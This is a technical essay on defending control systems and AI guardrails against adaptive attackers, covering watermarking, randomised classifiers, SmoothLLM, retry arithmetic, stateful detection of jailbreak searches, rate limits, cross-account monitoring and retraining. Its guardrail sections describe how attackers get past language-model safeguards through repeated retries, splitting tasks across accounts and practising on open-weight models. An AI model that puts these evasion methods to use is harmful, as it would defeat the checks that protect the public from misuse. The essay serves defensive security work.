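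Ordinary residual tests miss replayed readings because the recordings were genuine when the attacker made them. *DynaMark* (2025), which applies watermarking to the controllers of machine tools, shows that without a watermark the residuals during a replay are statistically indistinguishable from normal ones. With a watermark e, the detector calculates

r = z′ − Az − B(u + e)

where z is one reading, z′ the next, u the ordinary command, and A and B describe how the machine responds. If the readings are genuine, r contains only noise. If they are replayed, the expected response −Be is left over, so r is correlated with a signal that only the defender has.

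Suppose ordinary noise moves a reading by 1 unit and the watermark moves it by 0.2. Under replay, the correlation is about −0.19. A detector would typically need about 240 readings, or four minutes at one reading a second, before that correlation was three standard errors from zero. Doubling the watermark would cut this to about 75 readings but quadruple the variance it adds to the machine's motion. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) treats this choice as an optimisation problem in which the designer limits the loss of performance and finds the signal that gives the best detection within that limit.

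Watermarks are easy to add to existing plants. The design for nonlinear machines in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) keeps the same controller, estimator and detector, and adds only the signal. Watermarking is harder with cameras, because most tests assume a few simple readings and an explicit model of how they respond. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) therefore uses a neural network to compress each image to a short list of numbers before the test.

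The defender can publish the method and even the strength of the watermark signal. Only the signal's values have to stay secret, each until the readings that should contain its response have arrived. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) keeps these values inside the component that drives the actuator and shares them with nothing else. An attacker who can read the final commands can work out the watermark and add the right response to false readings, so the defender has to protect the command channel as well as the sensors. Protecting that channel would have been difficult with Stuxnet, which ran inside the controllers.

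Watermarking is also a poor defence against an attacker who adds a small, steady error to the live readings. The readings still respond to the watermark, so the correlation looks normal. A cumulative detector is better suited to that attack.

### Switching sensors and changing the dynamics

A defender can also vary which sensors the estimator uses. Giraldo, Cardenas and Sanfelice (2023), in *A Switching-based Moving Target Defense Against Sensor Attacks in Control Systems*, illustrate this with a machine that has one sensor and an alarm threshold of 0.1. When an attacker adds 0.3 to the sensor reading, the estimate shifts too, until the residual settles at exactly 0.1. This triggers no alarm, and the machine ends up 0.15 from where it should be. If the estimator uses the sensor only 30% of the time, at random, the false reading shifts the estimate less. The average residual rises to 0.19,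 which triggers the alarm, and the machine's deviation falls to 0.084.

However, the estimator now corrects its own errors only about half as fast, and the designer has to raise the alarm threshold somewhat because switching makes normal residuals larger. Permanently reducing the sensor's weight to 30% would give the same averages, so this example mainly shows the benefit of trusting a vulnerable sensor less. Switching has the practical advantage that operators can reserve it for when they suspect an attack.

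Giraldo and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the switching, but a careful defender shouldn't rely on that. In their example, an attacker who did know could stay below the same threshold by reducing the false shift to 0.16. The machine would then deviate by only 0.045, so the defence would still reduce the harm. If the attacker could also see which sensors were active at each moment, the randomness would add little.

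The most thorough approach is to vary how the controlled machine, or plant, behaves. Umsonst and colleagues describe two versions from earlier research. One randomly switches the plant's parameters, so an attacker who has learned how it responds soon has the wrong model, but the switching can make the plant run less well. The other attaches an auxiliary system whose behaviour changes randomly and depends on the plant but doesn't affect it. Tampering with the plant disturbs the auxiliary system, and the attacker can't forge its readings without knowing its current parameters. This version requires extra equipment or software.

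Designers can also vary the controller. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes changing the encoding of signals between the controller and the plant. Each side reverses the changes, so only an eavesdropper sees the system's behaviour keep changing.

All of these schemes rely on a secret sequence of parameters, which the two ends must share or generate from a common seed. The sequence has to last longer than an attacker needs to learn the current behaviour from recordings. If a plant switches between only four settings, a patient attacker can learn a model of each and then only has to recognise which one is running. Drawing new parameters each time avoids this, but engineers then have to show that the plant stays stable under every possible combination.

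## Randomising classifiers

Someone attacking a guardrail classifier can usually resend a blocked request, whereas an attacker on a power grid can rarely risk a failed attempt. If the classifier is random, each retry of the same request has a new chance of success. Randomness can therefore make a classifier weaker, depending largely on how many times the attacker can try.

### What a defender can randomise

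A defender can randomise the input before the classifier reads it, for example by rotating a picture or changing a few characters of text. They can also pick one of several models at random for each request, or keep one model and draw a new threshold each time. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) treats noise as another way of choosing a model at random, because each draw of noise turns the original classifier into a slightly different one.

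Defenders randomise a classifier in the hope that attackers can't target a boundary that keeps changing. Amich and Eshete (2021) argue in *Morphence* that a fixed model gives attackers time to find a weakness and then keep using it.

Some defenders add noise to the scores they report without changing the decisions. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that this does not reduce accuracy, whereas changing the input may. But a guardrail that tells users only "allowed" or "blocked" reports no score to add noise to.

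### Image defences that failed

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. Several early defences transformed each picture at random before classifying it, and they did well against the attacks of the time.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed how to attack randomised defences by optimising a picture against their average behaviour over many random transformations. A picture that fools the classifier under most of these transformations will probably fool it under the next one too. The attacker has to know what kinds of transformation are possible, but not which one the defence will use.

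In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether attackers had needed the averaging to break five defences. Attacks that used it had succeeded 100% of the time against all five, but ordinary attacks without it still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Most of these defences had too little randomness to hinder an attacker who ignored it.

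A later design called BaRT used 25 kinds of random transformation and lasted three years before researchers broke it. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that defences of this type had no real robustness on one set of photographs but kept a substantial amount on a set of very small pictures. Measured robustness also depends on how much computation the tester uses. In *DRIFT* (2025), a newer random defence lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy under the larger attacks when the attacker averaged over 20 draws instead of 5.

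### What Gao and colleagues concluded

Random transformations cause mistakes on ordinary pictures, so developers usually retrain the model on transformed pictures until it handles them well. Gao and colleagues show that this retraining also removes the protection. If a model gives the same answer whatever the random transformation, the transformation doesn't hinder an attacker.

They prove this for a simple classifier that sorts numbers into two groups, one centred on −1 and the other on +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table applies their formulas to an attacker who can shift each number by 0.5, and a defence that adds random noise with a mean and standard deviation of 1.

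| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Adjusted classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The last column shows the usual measure of robustness, which improves with noise. But the classifier gets fewer answers right under attack than it did with no defence. The noise itself causes some of the errors that the attacker would otherwise have caused, and the measure excludes those. Adjusting the classifier and taking a vote restores its accuracy but returns its robustness to the original level.

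The same thing happened with real pictures. After retraining, a version of BaRT with up to six transformations was over 90% accurate on ordinary pictures, but attacks on it almost always succeeded.

In a plain-language summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues advise against abandoning randomness altogether. Noise disrupts the search of an attacker who can't see inside the model and has few queries. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) similarly found, in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, that random defences helped against attackers with limited knowledge but failed against those with full knowledge, though more noise made their attacks harder. The benefit against attackers with limited knowledge shrinks if they can repeat queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based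 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that averaging five or ten answers to the same query weakened its defence, even when the attacker's total number of queries stayed the same.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise to get a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of a picture and return the most common answer. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. Then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the result, where

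R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, R is 0.64.

If heavy random noise rarely changes the answer, a much smaller deliberate edit can't change it either. The attacker's edit shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution overlaps too much with the old one for the vote to flip.

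The certificate holds against every attack within distance R, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier, and it works for any underlying model. It guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong. Because the defender estimates the probabilities from samples, the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty.

The noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues used a classifier that got 67% of pictures right without an attack, and could guarantee correct answers for 49% at a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 3, they used a classifier that got 44% right without an attack, and could guarantee correct answers for 12%. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels very slightly.

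The protection comes from the vote, so the noise can be the same every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reused one fixed set of noise for every picture. With about five or more noisy copies, fixed noise resisted attack as well as new noise drawn each time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this result, in which a vote over draws made in advance performs almost as well as the random classifier it replaces.

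### Why the guarantee transfers poorly to text

Two pictures a small distance apart nearly always show the same thing, but in text the number of characters changed is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a sentence changes four characters and reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase or a translation can change almost every character and keep the same harmful request. A certificate that covered any change of up to five characters would be valid but would cover hardly any of the disguises that attackers use.

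Noise is also harder to add to text than to images. A photograph stays recognisable under a lot of speckle, but a filter can't change a letter slightly. It has to replace or delete characters, which soon makes a request unreadable. Guarantees of this kind are therefore most useful against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters.

### Whether a mixture can beat the best single filter

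Theorists have proved results that seem to contradict each other. A small example, adapted from *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021), shows how both can be right.

Suppose requests lie on a line. Harmful ones start at 0, harmless ones are split equally between −1 and +1, and an attacker can disguise a harmful request by moving it one step either way. Filter A allows only requests at −1, and filter B allows only those at +1. Either filter alone blocks half the harmless requests and stops no attacks, because the attacker knows which way to move. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the filter for each request, half the harmless requests are still blocked, but the attacker has to guess which way to move and gets through only half the time. Any fixed filter that blocks no more than half the harmless requests must allow −1 or +1, so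 the attacker can always get through by moving requests there.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues nevertheless prove that for any random classifier with two possible answers, some fixed classifier has a total error under attack that is at least as low. In the original version of the example, the attacker can also disguise harmless inputs. The coin toss then reduces the total error from 100% to 75%, but a filter that blocks everything has a total error of only 50%, even though it would be useless as a product. A provider with a fixed allowance of false positives may therefore still gain from randomising. It should first try a weighted vote among the same models, though, since the proof shows that some such vote does at least as well on total error.

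The gain also depends on the order in which the attacker and defender act. In the example, the attacker knows the odds of the coin toss but must choose an attack before the coin lands. An attacker who sees the result first can choose an attack that gets past the selected filter, so the mixture is no better than its members. If the attacker commits before the defender chooses a filter, as when someone reuses a published jailbreak, the defender can choose the filter that works best against that attack and has no need to randomise.

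Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made the most direct case for mixtures in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They proved that if attackers incur some penalty for attacking, no fixed classifier is best against every attack and a mixture can do better. Their own mixture labelled 55% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a standard defence. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) then broke it with an attack designed for random mixtures, which shows that the earlier test was too easy but doesn't refute the theorem. Randomising has a stronger theoretical case when there are more than two possible answers, though a guardrail usually has only two, allow and block. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed multiclass examples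 where randomising significantly reduces the lowest error any defender can achieve.

A mixture of classifiers helps only if its members fail on different inputs, and real guardrails often fail on the same ones. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested four widely used guardrails with harmful prompts written to get past a different model. In one set of tests, the prompts passed about 82% of the time on average, so choosing one of the four guardrails at random for each prompt would have let through the same share.

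### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a harmful input has a 5% chance of passing a filter that makes a new random draw for each request. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 64% for 20 attempts, and 14% if the provider closes the account after three. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is true if the filter makes a fresh random draw for each attempt but not if it is an ordinary filter.

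Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker needs no skill and only has to see whether each attempt worked. Many tests miss the problem because they count one attempt per input. Sharad and colleagues don't allow attackers to resubmit a picture in their tests, which is reasonable for comparing attacks but hides this weakness.

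Randomness can improve a defence's score in a single-attempt test and still make it worse in use. DiffPure, a defence examined by Lucas and colleagues, adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up. It resisted 88% of attacks with fresh noise and 67% with the same noise every time. If every picture had the same 12% chance of failing on each attempt, resistance with fresh noise would fall to 68% after three attempts and 60% after four. If the failures were concentrated in a few pictures, it would fall more slowly. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) helps explain the high single-attempt score. It found that attacks computed under different random settings were almost uncorrelated (0.08 on average), so an attack prepared for one setting often fails on another.

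Random thresholds have the same problem. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) finds that the best defence in its model is to choose randomly among thresholds, and the attacker–plant game in the previous section gave a similar answer. But in that game, one alarm ended the attack. Suppose a guardrail picks a new threshold for each request, uniformly at random between 40 and 70, and blocks any request that scores above it. A harmful request that scores 65 passes one time in six, so the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 97%. A persistent attacker in effect faces the most lenient threshold, while an honest user who asks only once may get a strict one.

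### One draw for each user

The provider can instead make one random draw for each account and keep it. Repeating a request then doesn't help an attacker, because the same filter checks it every time. The table compares the two designs for an input that passes 5% of draws.

| Attempts with the same input | New draw for every request | One draw for each account |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 5% |
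| Three attempts on one account | 14% | 5% |
| 20 attempts on one account | 64% | 5% |
| Three attempts on each of 20 accounts | 95% | 64% |

The last row shows the main weakness: an attacker now needs many accounts instead of many requests. The imaginary provider in the threat statement assumes an attacker with 200 accounts, who would almost certainly find one that lets the input through. Tying the draw to something harder to get in bulk, such as a verified identity, would be better.

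A fixed draw also gives each account a fixed boundary, so an attacker can map it by changing the wording and seeing what passes, as with any ordinary classifier. A jailbreak found this way may not work on other accounts, though, so publishing it would help other attackers less. An honest user whose account gets a filter that wrongly flags their work will have the same requests blocked every day. The provider could offer a new draw on request, but attackers would ask for one too.

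Another option is to calculate the draw from the text of the request and a secret key. Identical requests then get identical treatment on every account, but adding a space may be enough to get a new draw. For malware detection, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes a design that avoids this by encrypting every file with the same secret key before the detector reads it. An attacker gains nothing by repeating an attack, and the defender can replace a stolen key, though the detector would presumably need retraining each time.

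### Random defences for language models

Some jailbreaks from 2023 ended in a string of seemingly meaningless characters that a computer search had found. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) showed in *SmoothLLM* that replacing about 10% of the characters in these strings reduced the jailbreaks' success rate to below 1% in some tests.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. It then checks which responses are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. If an altered copy defeats the jailbreak with probability α, then N copies (for odd N) defeat it with probability

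Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t greater than N/2

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 80% and five copies, the jailbreak still succeeds 5.8% of the time, so 20 attempts would succeed with about 70% probability. With 11 copies it succeeds 1.2% of the time, and 20 attempts succeed with about 21% probability. More copies make the vote less random and retries less useful, but the provider has to run its model 11 times for every request, which few could afford.

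Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM cut the success rates of two of the four attacks they tested to near zero, and also resisted a version of one attack adapted to SmoothLLM. They describe the loss of performance on ordinary tasks as small but not negligible. Their proof assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters change, but this need not be true of real jailbreaks. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a probabilistic certificate instead.

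The larger limitation is that a jailbreak in plain language still works after a few characters are changed. According to *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), character changes gave only moderate protection against such jailbreaks and reduced ordinary performance too much to justify that protection. The paper proposes random transformations that keep the meaning of the prompt, which should do less damage to honest requests.

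*AlcaTRAz* (2026) transforms the prompt by a specific rule before the language model reads it. Its threat model includes an attacker who knows that such a defence is running but not which rule it uses. The experiments, however, use only fixed attacks by people unaware of the defence, so they can't show whether keeping the rule secret helps. The evaluation on harmless prompts also measures only part of the harm to users whose requests the defence spoils.

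### Rotating the models

Amich and Eshete's Morphence uses a pool of models and, after a set number of queries, replaces it with a new pool prepared in advance. To make a pool, it slightly alters copies of one original model, retrains each copy on different data, and trains some on attacks. For each input, it uses the answer of the most confident model.

Morphence did better against five attack methods than a single model trained on attacks did, in tests on two sets of small pictures. All five methods already existed, so none was designed to attack a rotating pool of models. Amich and Eshete expected models made from the same original to share many weaknesses, so they retrained each on different data.

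A guardrail would need a different schedule. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, a budget of 10,000 queries would run out in less than 90 seconds. If the provider counted only blocked requests and blocked 0.05% of traffic, the same budget would last two days. Each new pool could also have new weaknesses, so the provider would have to red-team it before use.

It is unclear whether any large AI provider randomises or rotates its guardrails in production. A provider that does should publish how often the same harmful input gets through within 1, 3 and 20 attempts.

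## Detecting an attacker who is searching for the boundary

An attacker who can't see a guardrail classifier's score has to find its boundary by trial and error, and most of the trials fail. When Perez and Sharma had people red-team four systems, the red-teamers made between about 53,000 and 198,000 attempts for every serious bypass they found. The attempts also tend to resemble each other, because each is usually a small change to an earlier one. A classifier that judges every request separately misses this pattern, but monitoring requests in batches can reveal it during the search.

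### How many flags a search leaves

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests. An honest user who sends 100 requests a day then has one blocked about every 20 days. The table compares this user with a security professional, who has a fifth of their requests blocked, and with two kinds of attacker. The automated search uses 660,000 queries, as in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its February 2026 attack, and the table assumes that half of them are blocked. The patient attacker comes from the imaginary provider's threat statement and has 10,000 requests blocked over three months.

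| Who is sending requests | Flags per account in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1.5 |
| Security professional | 600 |
| Automated search from one account | 330,000 |
| Automated search from 200 accounts | 1,650 |
| Patient attacker with 200 accounts | 17 |

Ordinary users are easy to tell from any of the attackers. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, only about four ordinary accounts in a million would get ten or more flags in a month. An attacker with 200 accounts would have to stay under about 300 flags a month in total to look ordinary, and at that rate the automated search would take more than 90 years.

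The security professional gets 35 times as many flags as each of the patient attacker's accounts, so a provider that only counts flags will suspend the professional first. Providers therefore also have to look at what the blocked requests have in common.

### Revealing less in each refusal

An attacker needs more attempts to find the boundary when each refusal reveals less. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, a study of image classifiers, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note that attacks using only the final label can need tens of thousands of very similar queries. A provider should therefore never return the filter's score, and shouldn't say which phrase or rule triggered the block.

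Feedback on answer quality also helps attackers. In the public challenge described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), red-teamers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automated grader on one of the eight questions. A real attacker has no such grader and may not know whether an answer is right.

Vague refusals mostly burden honest users, who can't tell how to rephrase a harmless request. A provider could also hide the block by passing the request to a weaker model without telling the user. Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to an older model, but it tells the user. Telling the user seems better, since people need to know which model wrote their answer, and an attacker might recognise the weaker model anyway.

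### Limiting rates

A cap on blocked requests works better than a cap on all requests. A cap of 1,000 requests a day per account would stretch the automated search to almost two years on one account, but to little more than three days on 200 accounts. With a cap of ten blocked requests a day per account, the same search would take more than five months on 200 accounts, and an ordinary user would have to send about 20,000 requests in a day to reach the cap.

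The security professional would reach the cap within a morning. A company that sends all its customers' requests through a single account would reach it too, since 100,000 harmless requests produce about 50 flags. The provider could ask such companies to tag each request with an anonymous customer label, and apply the cap to each label.

### Linking similar queries

Researchers first tried to detect searches in image classification. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) stored each user's recent pictures in compressed form and measured how close each new picture was to the 50 nearest earlier ones. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. One existing attack triggered an average of 288 detections before it succeeded, and another triggered 6,377. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is about the maximum rate for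 a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, even the attack with fewer detections needs nearly 300 accounts to get one picture misclassified.

An attacker with many accounts can avoid this by sending only a few pictures from each. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore compares each query with earlier ones from all users and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them. It initially stopped every attack its developers tried.

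These results didn't hold against attackers who adapted to the detectors. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) raised attackers' success from almost 0% to almost 100% against four detectors, including Blacklight. A similarity detector has its own boundary, and each rejection tells an attacker something about where it is.

Later detectors look at more than the closest match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to its most similar predecessors and examines the shape of the resulting network, because a search branches out and advances in a way that unrelated pictures don't. The adaptive attack that beat two older detectors 78% and 88% of the time beat this one 4% of the time, and the detector's false positive rate was 0.04%.

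Lee and colleagues try to distinguish attackers from harmless users whose queries also look alike, such as a security camera sending nearly identical frames. An attacker searching for the boundary bases each query on the answer to the one before, so the classifier's scores are related over time. They expect no such relation in the camera's scores. Their detector found all the attack sequences they tested, with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. Even 6% is far too high for automatic suspensions. They also keep some of the similarity calculation random and secret, so that attackers can't work out in advance which queries will look unrelated.

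The same distinction should help with language models. A developer testing a product may send a thousand nearly identical prompts, but usually writes them in advance instead of changing each in response to the last refusal.

### Monitoring across accounts

Attackers on language models can also split a harmful task among accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack for hacking tasks. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught it only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

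Their defence starts with an ordinary monitor that gives each request a suspicion score. Software then groups the request with others of similar meaning, whichever account they came from. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. The defence adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

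| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Monitoring across accounts is better in both settings, but the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large public service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The false positive rate of 1.5% is also too high for blocking, because a service with a million conversations a day would wrongly refuse 15,000 of them. A provider could instead use this kind of monitor to choose which accounts to review.

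Brown and colleagues then let six red-teamers attack the monitor for two months with full access to its scores and groupings. The red-teamers found ways to scatter related requests among different groups, so the final version compares each request with several nearby groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreakers, because they reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. This is encouraging for detecting a boundary search, although the monitor was not designed for that.

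### Reviewing and suspending accounts

A reviewer who reads an account's blocked requests together can often distinguish an attacker searching for the boundary from a security professional with just as many flags. The professional's flags will probably come from different parts of a real project, while the attacker's are likely to be one request reworded hundreds of times. Review takes staff time and means that employees read private conversations, so the provider should limit it to accounts with unusually many flags.

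Suspension forces the attacker to get a new account after each batch of failures. UK AISI ran its attack on accounts exempt from suspension, and says that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on standard accounts. Its figure of $330 therefore leaves out what would probably be a large part of a real attacker's costs. Chen and colleagues suggest suspending the account a random number of queries after detection to hide which query triggered the suspension, although the attacker can use those extra queries.

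The imaginary provider suspends an account after 50 blocked requests. An ordinary user would take nearly three years to reach that total, while the security professional would take two and a half days. The provider should count only recent blocked requests, have a person review the account before suspending it, and offer an appeal.

A milder option is to make the boundary stricter for suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts assessed as higher risk, and that the company's monitoring uses more context for high-risk users. This limits what an attacker gets without cutting anyone off. But a stricter boundary also produces more refusals, which could make an honest user look even more suspicious. A provider can avoid this by counting only the requests that its normal boundary would have blocked.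 OpenAI doesn't report how often it wrongly classifies an account as higher risk.

### Analysing traffic afterwards

Classifiers that run during a conversation have to be fast and use little compute. Offline monitoring doesn't have these limits, so Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers there to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks in past traffic. Anthropic uncovered a hacking campaign in 2025 by combining evidence from separate sessions. According to Brown and colleagues, the attackers had targeted thirty victims and split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

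Offline analysis can't take back an answer, but it is still useful if the attacker needs help for a long time. Anthropic assumes in its safeguards report that someone without expertise would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to build a chemical or biological weapon. It is somewhat uncertain about this, since a person might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out without the model. For harm that takes one short answer, such as a working exploit, offline analysis mainly protects against later attackers.

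The burden falls on everyone's privacy, because the provider has to keep conversations in order to analyse them.

### Retraining on what the monitoring finds

Once a provider has found a jailbreak, it can train the classifier to block similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each, had a language model generate about a thousand variations, and retrained an input classifier on them. Attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified versions that the classifier hadn't seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often.

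Anthropic repeated the test with about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. After it trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half, the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though putting it into production can take days. The new classifier also produced more false positives on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9% to 21.5%.

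The red-teamers wrote all these prompts before the new classifier existed, so the 0.53% measures how well retraining stops attackers who don't change their methods. An attacker who adapts to the new boundary would probably do better.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) gives some evidence from ten months of timestamped real-world conversations. Retraining a detector every week on its own verdicts cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% false positives. This worked because universal jailbreaks changed slowly. A detector that learns from its own verdicts may overlook entirely new techniques, so the study adds a separate method for finding them. Test sets also go out of date. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a production guardrail through six rounds of updates and warns that a guardrail can do well on established benchmarks and still fail on newer threats.

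In 2025 Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days. It also expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Even if that forecast held, an attacker could still have dozens of usable days a year. By June 2026 Anthropic was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. OpenAI also has a 24-hour response programme. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, fixing the weakness and testing again. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing.

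### Verifying identity for sensitive uses

Identity checks make it harder to get accounts in bulk, which strengthens every measure that counts something per account. They also help security professionals, because a provider can relax the boundary for users whose identity it has verified. Anthropic manually vets users who need access without its real-time classifiers, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how it protects its own systems. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through an access programme.

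Vetting by organisation is hardest on independent researchers, students and small firms. It also gives attackers a reason to steal exempt customers' accounts. Anthropic pays outside companies to look for leaked access keys, especially those of exempt customers, and keeps monitoring what those customers do.

### Searches the provider can't observe

An attacker can practise on an open-weight model and send the provider only the finished jailbreak. Chen and colleagues state that their detector can't, by definition, catch an attack prepared entirely offline. Attackers who query the provider's model to build their own copy leave traces, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) mentions similarity detectors designed for that case, but an attacker who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to build a copy.

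An attacker can also avoid the search by buying a jailbreak or finding one on a forum. The jailbreak may work on the first try without raising any flags. The provider then has to find it where people share it, which is why Anthropic also has its contractors watch public forums and black markets.

Other attackers spread their attempts over several companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how a refused attacker tries one model after another until they give up, attract attention or find a weak one. Each company sees only the failed attempts on its own models. Companies could compare fingerprints of known jailbreaks without exchanging whole conversations, though rewording a jailbreak would defeat an exact match.

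A patient attacker may never need a jailbreak if they can split a task into harmless parts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that tasks split this way often escaped even a monitor that compared separate conversations. *Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking what a user has got the system to produce over time, rather than inferring intent from single sessions. This could catch someone who never asks a suspicious question, but it requires a long record of each user's work, and a chemistry student's record might look alarming too.

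All of these records conflict with limits on data retention. Blacklight stores only fingerprints and clears them about once a day. Feng and colleagues cite its developers' estimate that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years, but that estimate is for an attack that takes many queries. Someone who needs only a few dozen answers could spread the queries over several months and outlast a 30-day record. If a customer's contract forbids retention, there is nothing to analyse afterwards.

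### Why a grid control centre has less to count

An attacker on a power grid can learn the system by observing its readings, without making any queries or failed attempts. The first false reading the attacker sends may already be part of the finished attack, and it may raise no alarm.

Rate limits and suspensions have no equivalent here. Cumulative alarms can catch an attacker who tests small false readings on the live system, but a careful attacker can test them in a simulation first.

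The operator can still look for the break-in that allowed the attacker to listen. Whoever attacked the small Polish heat and power plant explored its network before stopping the controllers. Unfamiliar logins or connections during such reconnaissance are a grid's closest equivalent to a series of blocked requests. Someone who taps a radio link or cable from outside may not leave even those signs. Encrypting the readings would stop that attacker from learning much, so for exposed links, encryption is a better use of money than more monitoring.
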